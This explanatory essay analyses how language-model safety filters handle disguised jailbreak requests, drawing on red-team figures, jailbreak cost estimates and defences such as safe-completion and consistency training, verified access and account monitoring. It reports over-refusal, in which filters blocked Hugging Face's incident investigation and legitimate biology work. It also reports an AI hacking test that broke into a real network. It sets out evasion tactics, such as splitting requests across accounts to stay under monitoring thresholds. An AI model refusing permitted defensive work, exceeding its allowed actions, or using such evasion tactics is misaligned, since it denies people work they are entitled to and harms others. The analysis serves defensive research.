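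Partial success may be of little use to someone who needs many answers. The team used that 60% in a simple model, which it calls illustrative, of projects with many steps. If a project needed ten detailed answers and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But the chances are not independent if one jailbreak works on every question, and an attacker can retry a failed step.

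The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so its results are a poor guide to how a filter that people would accept would perform. A later version, built to block help with chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a large set of test jailbreaks, while the model's own refusals blocked 14%. But these were stored attacks, and red teamers had not had a chance to adapt to the new version.

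The second generation began with the exchange classifier, which evaluates the request and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues later built two systems on the same principle that use less compute. In the "two-stage" system, the first classifier passes only suspicious exchanges to a second, which uses more compute. The production system replaces the first classifier with a detector that monitors the model's internal activity. In the table, a universal jailbreak is one that got the model to answer all eight test questions.

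| System | Serious failures | Rate per 1,000 queries | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for a universal jailbreak (four cases) |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for a universal jailbreak (one case) |
| Two-stage system | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average for a serious failure |
| Production system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 hours for the only serious failure |

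The rise from 27 hours to 100 is the least reliable comparison here. The red teamers reported their own hours, and one unusually slow or unlucky person could account for the whole difference. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

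The failure rates are more informative but imprecise. The production system had only one failure, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand queries, above the rate measured for the old pair. The three newer systems together had eight failures in 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand. That is less than half the old rate and somewhat better evidence of an improvement, although Anthropic changed the prizes and half of the questions for the last two systems.

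The exchange classifier achieved this improvement while blocking fewer honest users. It refused 0.038% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older pair, but used about 50% more compute. The production system refused 0.050% and used far less compute than either.

A prize programme can also miss jailbreaks that a determined expert would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

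### Hours and dollars to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tried to break many companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's biology safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

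That is about 40 times as much work, but the institute has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It reports that the answers these jailbreaks produce are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The filters made attackers work harder but barely reduced the quality of the answers, as with the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested.

More recently reported attack times are still in hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to Penligent, the team then found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it was shown, but the institute expected further testing to find similar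 ones.

This happened even though OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That search may have removed many easier ones, so the institute's results don't show that it was wasted.

An outsider would probably need longer than the institute's testers. In an earlier collaboration on biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, let the testers read its safety monitor's reasoning, and switched off some enforcement. An attacker without this help would learn less from each failure and could lose their account. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

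Protection also depends on the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's red team said that breaking one model's biology safeguards took about five hours. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, jailbreaks outside biology are often much easier to find. The report attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them, and describes almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

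FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has estimated the effort in dollars. Its program combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts and looked for jailbreaks that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these estimates of what an attacker would spend to find one:

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
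|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, and probably over $14,000 |

These are costs for one program, and FAR.AI cautions that a model can pass its tests without being secure. An expert may find a cheaper attack. At $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400. FAR.AI also found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust.

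### Weighing each success by its quality

In the invented example of 1,000 harmful requests, 9 plain and 60 disguised requests got past the filter on the first try, and about 990 people succeeded if everyone made up to five disguised tries. Those totals count every answer as equally useful. The next table weights each disguised answer by the share of its quality that it keeps, so two answers at half quality count as one full answer.

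| Quality that survives the disguise | Refused people give up | Everyone makes up to five disguised tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 | about 990 |
| 92% (the average for Opus 4.6) | about 64 | about 911 |
| 66% (the milder disguise on Opus 4) | about 49 | about 653 |
| 44% (the more damaging one) | about 35 | about 436 |
| 15% (the same one, after allowing for guessing) | about 18 | about 149 |

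If attackers are persistent and disguising a request doesn't lower the quality of the answer, the filter prevents about 1% of the harm. If the only disguises that work reduce the answer to 44% of its original quality, the filter prevents more than half. Just as many people get an answer in both cases, so counting only successful jailbreaks would miss the difference.

The result also depends on how quality is measured. The more damaging disguise appears to leave 44% of the model's usefulness before allowing for guessing, but only 15% after. An answer of half the quality may also be much more or less than half as useful to the attacker. A fraudster can correct a clumsy message and use it, while one wrong step in a long laboratory procedure may make the whole attempt fail.

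Attackers also have less reason to disguise a request if the disguise makes the answer worse. In the earlier example of an answer worth $100, disguising the request brought an expected gain of $59. If the disguise leaves only 44% of the answer's value, the gain falls to about $25, so fewer people will find the effort worthwhile.

### Who the costs deter

Disguising a request takes effort and can make the answer less accurate, which should deter people who don't want the answer much or lack the skill to find a disguise. The loss of accuracy should also affect novices more than experts, because novices can't easily tell when an answer is wrong, while experts can correct the mistakes.

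The answers to some payloads are also easy to find elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. An attacker has no reason to spend seven hours finding a disguise for one of these questions, but the filter prevents little harm because the attacker can search the web instead. Requiring more effort from attackers protects most when the model offers help that is hard to get any other way.

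The time and money needed to disguise a request are less likely to deter states and organised criminals, who can pay experts and reuse a jailbreak on many requests. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks for hacking. If a group spends 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then uses it for 1,000 requests, the search time averages six minutes per request.

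Sharing jailbreaks also saves later attackers time. FAR.AI says that some parts of its successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code collections, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes. The measured time to find a jailbreak therefore applies only to the first attacker. But a company is likely to notice and block a shared jailbreak sooner than one that a single group keeps secret.

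Companies can also make it harder for an attacker to keep trying. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If repeated refusals lead to such a flag, each failed disguise would make the next one less likely to work, unlike the independent tries in the invented example. An attacker with many accounts could avoid some of this, and an honest user flagged by mistake would be refused more often.

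Attackers can also switch to a different model, as several did in the company case reports. FAR.AI expects most refused attackers to try several models, although its tests did not follow any real attackers. If they do, making one model cost $14,000 to break adds little protection when another that is good enough costs $58 to break.

An attacker who needs the best available answers, though, may do better to disguise a request to a strong, guarded model than to ask a weaker model openly. On all five sets of questions in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had a higher average score with disguised requests than the older Sonnet 4.5 had with plain ones. For such an attacker, the filter can encourage disguising requests more than switching models.

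## Choosing a filter that rewards disguise less

A company can make disguise less worthwhile by having its filter treat plain and disguised requests alike, or by ensuring that the answers it lets through are of little use to an attacker. It can also block more requests of every kind, but then honest users lose answers too.

Some improvements help a filter do the same job better. Classifiers that read the request and answer together make fewer serious mistakes, weekly retraining helps a detector recognize new versions of old jailbreaks, and misleading replies can make an automated search for jailbreaks stop too early. Other measures change what the filter judges, and the best documented of these is OpenAI's safe-completion training.

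### Judging the answer

Safe-completion training bases the verdict on what an answer would help someone do. Yuan and colleagues describe it in these steps:

1. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the written safety policy for that subject, and tells it to consult the policy before answering.
2. The model chooses between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.
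3. Another model, which also has the policy, discards any unsafe answers.
4. OpenAI trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers. It leaves the policy out of the request, so the model has to learn to recall it.
5. The new model then practises on more requests. Grading models score each answer's safety, s, and its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

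Suppose a request sounds innocent but a full answer would be dangerous. The full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safe alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of response. Under refusal training, the full answer would have earned the highest score if the request counted as harmless.

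Multiplying the scores can let extra helpfulness make up for a minor breach of the policy. An answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.63, slightly more than the general explanation. The graders also see both the request and the answer, so a good disguise might still influence their scores.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. Under the old version, the model refused any request that looked like a search for instructions, while the new version forbids answers that would make wrongdoing materially easier. Intent still matters when a user openly states a plan to cause harm, because the model should then refuse to give even general information. A user who hides the plan can therefore get more information, but only what the policy allows. When given the neutrally worded request, GPT-5 withheld the technical details that o3 had provided.

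### What safe completions changed

Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two released models that differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

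| How the request reads | Safety in the matched pair | Helpfulness of safe answers in the matched pair | Safety of GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Openly harmful | About the same | More than 1 point higher on a 4-point scale | 10 percentage points higher |

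The dual-use row matters most for disguise, because a harmful request that imitates professional work would usually fall into it. The gain in the matched pair very likely comes from the training method, but the 9-point difference may come partly from GPT-5's other improvements.

When the safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers also tended to be less dangerous. People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 requests about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time.

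The biology results are less encouraging. On 620 requests, the matched models were about equally safe, although the safe-completion model was roughly half a point more helpful. The controlled experiment therefore found no safety gain in a subject where, according to Yuan and colleagues, most high-risk requests are dual-use. GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3 on biology, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from safe completions.

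All of these tests used a fixed set of requests, so no attacker could adapt to the new training. Judging the answer also works only if the answer itself is dangerous. It would not have stopped the dating-app studio, whose messages were ordinary flirtation, or someone who splits a project into parts that are each safe to answer. Leaving out detail is not always enough either, since some high-level answers in the OpenSafeIntent tests were still unsafe.

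### Treating a disguised request like the plain one

Consistency training uses a model's response to a plain harmful request to correct its response to the disguised version. In an older form of the method, developers train the model to repeat its answer to the plain request when it gets the disguised one. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model on its own answers to the disguised request.

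They start with two copies of a model. The teacher never changes and sees only the plain request. The student sees the disguised request and writes an answer. For each word of that answer, the training program compares how likely the two copies were to write it:

gap = log P(word, for the student given the disguised request) − log P(word, for the teacher given the plain request)

For example, the student might begin agreeing to help with a first word it gave a probability of 60%. The teacher, which is given the plain request and is about to refuse, might give the same word 1%. The gap is log 60, or about 4.1, and training makes the student less likely to start that way. After many such corrections, the student refuses the disguised request too.

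Han and colleagues trained three fairly small models on 100 harmful requests paired with disguised versions, and tested them on 100 others. Training cut the success rate of disguised requests from between 32% and 38% to at most 1%. The researchers also trained an attacking model separately against each target. It succeeded 97% of the time on average against the original models, and hardly ever against the retrained ones.

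That last result may partly reflect the attacker's training, since it learned from rewards for harmful answers and had little to learn from if almost every attempt failed. The paper also gives the attacker's average success rate against the older method as 5%, 13% and 87% in different places, so it is unclear how much better the new method resists this attacker. The new method has a clearer advantage in preserving a model's abilities. The older method reduced gpt-oss-20b to less than 10% accuracy on three general tests, while the new one preserved much more of the model's ability.

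If a model refuses both the plain and disguised versions of a request, disguising it doesn't help. But the method can only extend refusals that the model already gives to plain requests, and someone has to decide what the plain version is. In one example, the trained model refused to write a film scene of a scammer phoning a victim because the scene was a disguised request for a scam script. A screenwriter might send the same request in good faith. Many dual-use requests have no single plain version for the model to match.

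### Pairing harmful requests with harmless lookalikes

As with the DARWIN filter, harmless examples written like jailbreaks can keep a model from refusing everything in that style. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, built the WildJailbreak training set on this principle. Its 262,000 examples cover plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble each kind.

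Jiang and colleagues then trained a small Llama 2 model on different parts of the set:

| Safety examples in training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests resembling jailbreaks that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and disguised | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% |

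Training on plain requests did little to stop disguised harmful ones. Training on harmful requests alone stopped nearly all of them, but the resulting model refused far more harmless requests than the model trained on all four types. It complied with 30 fewer of the 2,000 harmful requests in the test and refused 132 more of the 250 harmless ones.

A standard test would have missed most of this damage. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound alarming, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%. A company therefore has to test its filter on harmless requests written in the style of a disguise to find out whether the filter refuses too many of them.

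The harmless examples may even have helped the model resist unfamiliar attacks. Jailbreaks shared online worked 14.0% of the time on the model trained on all four types, and 36.7% on the one trained only on harmful requests. Karne's lookalikes had the opposite effect on a classifier whose training data contained no harmful requests in the same indirect style. Lookalikes seem to work best when the training data includes both harmful and harmless examples in every style.

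These results come from an old model, and the test requests came from the same program as the training requests. WildJailbreak also lacks any disguise good enough to pass OpenAI's moderation filter, because Jiang and colleagues collected their disguises from real conversations that the filter had flagged.

### Counting false alarms

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful and disguised. A filter that detects 90% of them and blocks 0.1% of harmless requests will stop 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about 8% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

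The false alarms won't be spread evenly. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless requests resemble attacks, perhaps because they come from biologists or penetration testers. The filter might block 800 of these and 200 of the other 989,900. The overall false positive rate is still 0.1%, but it is 8% for these professionals.

Now suppose the company tightens the filter to catch more disguised attacks. Most classifiers give each request a score, and the company chooses the score at which they block it. Lowering this threshold adds the requests just below it. The remaining disguised attacks are there because they imitate harmless requests, and the requests they imitate are there as well. With invented figures, the result might be:

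| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks caught, out of 100 | 90 | 97 |
| Harmless lookalikes blocked, out of 10,000 | 800 | 3,000 |
| Other harmless requests blocked, out of 989,900 | 200 | 300 |

At the lower threshold, the company catches seven more attacks but also blocks 2,300 more harmless requests, 2,200 of which are lookalikes. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for biological weapons but not for petty fraud. The lower threshold helps more if attackers are persistent. If each of the 100 attackers made five independent tries, about 41 would succeed at the original threshold and about 14 at the lower one.

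A second, slower check could remove many false alarms. At the original threshold, it would examine only 1,090 requests out of a million. If it cleared 90% of the harmless ones and kept 95% of the attacks, the company would block about 100 harmless requests and still catch about 85 attacks. But a second check that reads the same text may make the same mistakes as the first.

Real detectors also tend to flag lookalikes more often than ordinary harmless requests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests seven existing detectors, each set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless requests, on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Five of the seven flagged more of these, and the worst flagged 55%. Adding lookalikes to the detectors' training reduced false alarms for all seven, but six then caught fewer attacks,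 including one whose detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 after the Amazon report shows the same trade-off in a product. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, the technique had only got the model to do routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

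So the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, yet blocking it caused more false alarms for programmers. Anthropic does not say how many more. The company was also under unusual pressure, because the US government had responded to the report with export controls that led it to suspend the model entirely. A better reason for blocking the technique is that someone might have extended it to more dangerous tasks.

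When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, and the rate varies widely between professions. Even after the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier, questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Each false alarm is less harmful, though, because the biologist still gets an answer from Opus 5.

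### When a filter blocks the defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on their own machines, and it helped them do work in hours that would usually take days.

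*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not supposed to block, so a Fable refusal here was a false positive by the company's own rules.

Hugging Face's investigators also couldn't easily reword their request, because they had to submit the actual attack commands for the model to analyse. But an attacker can describe a plan in neutral terms, so a filter that reacts to alarming content can obstruct the victim of an attack more than the attacker.

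Cisco Talos calls this drawback a "safety penalty" and argues that it gives attackers the advantage. Talos says the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost, and it states that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Willison recounts that five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI revealed that its own test of a new model's hacking skills had caused it. The attacker was therefore not a criminal with an uncensored model. The incident is good evidence that a filter can block urgent defensive work, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

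Other defenders have complained too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them face high refusal rates on all the leading models, and Anthropic acknowledges that many users have called Fable's safeguards too broad. Complaints are a poor measure of refusal rates, because people whose requests go through have no reason to complain. Security teams would produce better evidence by following Talos's advice to record how often models refuse them.

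### Checking who is asking

When the text of a request can't show whether someone is an honest professional, a company can check the person instead. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer verified access, in which users who pass a check face fewer restrictions.

OpenAI began with Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduced classifier refusals for vetted defenders using GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two newer levels of access. Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to do better at specialised tasks such as proving that a flaw can be exploited.

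OpenAI measured the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers complained about its refusals.

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself refused nearly all of them. A company that relaxes only its classifiers for vetted users may leave most of the problem unsolved. But the test covers only the most sensitive work, and Daybreak Blue may help much more with tasks such as analysing malware.

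Anthropic says its Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access, starting with the models Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Business customers can apply for any level, and subscribers to several other plans can apply for one, Defense Access. People outside the programme can still review code and sort through security alerts, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes biology safeguards for professionals in that field.

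With verified access, permission belongs to the account, so claiming to be a penetration tester in a request no longer helps. An attacker has to invent a convincing identity, steal a verified account or recruit someone who has one, all of which are harder than typing a job title. But a stolen account is also more valuable if it comes with weaker safeguards, so OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, physical devices that protect an account even if someone steals the password.

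Verified access can also make a strict filter more tolerable for everyone else. In the example with the lower threshold, suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 lookalikes come from verified users who no longer face the filter. The filter would then block about 600 lookalikes instead of 3,000. With the 300 other false alarms, the total would be about 900, which is fewer than at the original threshold. The filter would still catch 97 of the 100 attacks, provided that few attackers pass the verification check.

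In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many impostors have applied, how many got in, or how many honest applicants it turned away. Some people, such as independent researchers without an employer, will find it hard to prove that they are legitimate. Vetting also takes time, which a company under attack doesn't have. Hugging Face advises others to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it.

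### Watching the whole account

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a harmful project split into harmless-looking parts. Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across messages or conversations. Anthropic lists "offline monitoring", which happens after the model has answered, among Fable 5's safeguards, but gives no measurements of how well it works.

An invented example shows what reviewing accounts could add. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of an attacker's messages and 2% of an ordinary user's. Blocking only the flagged messages would let 80% of the attacker's through. If the company instead reviewed every account with at least three flagged messages out of 20, it would review about 79% of attackers and 0.7% of ordinary users, assuming the verdicts on different messages are independent.

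A security professional would be more likely to face a review, with a chance of about 60% if 15% of their messages looked suspicious. So account-level monitoring still has the problem of lookalikes, though a reviewer can ask for an explanation or check a contract before restricting anyone. Verified access helps here too, because the company already knows who the professionals are.

Attackers can respond by spreading their messages across several accounts. Someone who sent the same 20 messages from ten accounts, two from each, would never reach three suspicious messages on any of them. The company would have to link the accounts by other means, such as payment details. An attacker who needs only one missing fact may not leave a pattern, and the model may already have given the dangerous answer by the time a reviewer notices something. Monitoring is therefore better suited to long projects,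 such as breaking into a network, than to single questions.

It also requires the company to keep records of what people ask. Anthropic says an earlier version of the rules for its cyber programme required members to allow this. Some businesses prefer that an AI company store nothing, and a security team investigating a break-in may have good reason to want the same. Hugging Face said one advantage of using GLM-5.2 was that the stolen credentials in its logs never left its own systems.

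### Comparing the options

| Option | What a disguise can still gain | Main cost | Best available measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower blocking threshold | Less than before, until attackers find a closer imitation | Harmless lookalikes are the first to suffer | One technique against Fable 5 blocked more than 99% of the time, with an unknown rise in false alarms |
| Safe completions | General information, or a harmful whole made of safe parts | Honest experts get less detail | Safer answers to dual-use requests in a matched comparison, but not in biology |
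| Consistency training | Little, if the model refuses the plain version | Possible refusals of honest fiction and similar work | Success of disguised requests cut from 32–38% to 1% or less on three models |
| Training with paired lookalikes | An advantage for styles missing from the training data | Writing and checking the examples | 1.7% of attacks succeeded, and the model refused 1.6% of lookalikes |
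| Verified access | Nothing from a false claim, but a lot from a stolen account | Vetting, delay and exclusion | Completion of advanced requests raised from 1.5% to 95.0%, with no count of impostors |
| Account-level monitoring | Single answers, or projects spread over many accounts | Loss of privacy, and late detection | No figures from Anthropic |

The percentages come from different models and tests, so readers can't use them to rank the options. A company could also combine the options by training a model with paired lookalikes and safe completions, putting a classifier around it, and offering verified access to professionals whom the classifier blocks.

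The right combination of safeguards depends on the information requested. If a single detailed answer could contribute to mass deaths, a company has good reason to accept many false alarms, and monitoring after the event comes too late. Verified access and account-level monitoring are more useful for hacking, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge and a project takes many steps.

Which of two filters looks better can also depend on the harmless requests used to test them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the detector SelfDefend caught 99% of attacks and flagged 4% of ordinary harmless requests. SmoothLLM caught 95% and flagged 6%, so SelfDefend looked better on both measures. But on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, SelfDefend flagged 55% and SmoothLLM 4%. The attacks contained odd strings of text that a program had found, so a buyer worried about disguised requests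 would need to repeat the test with harmful requests that read like ordinary work.
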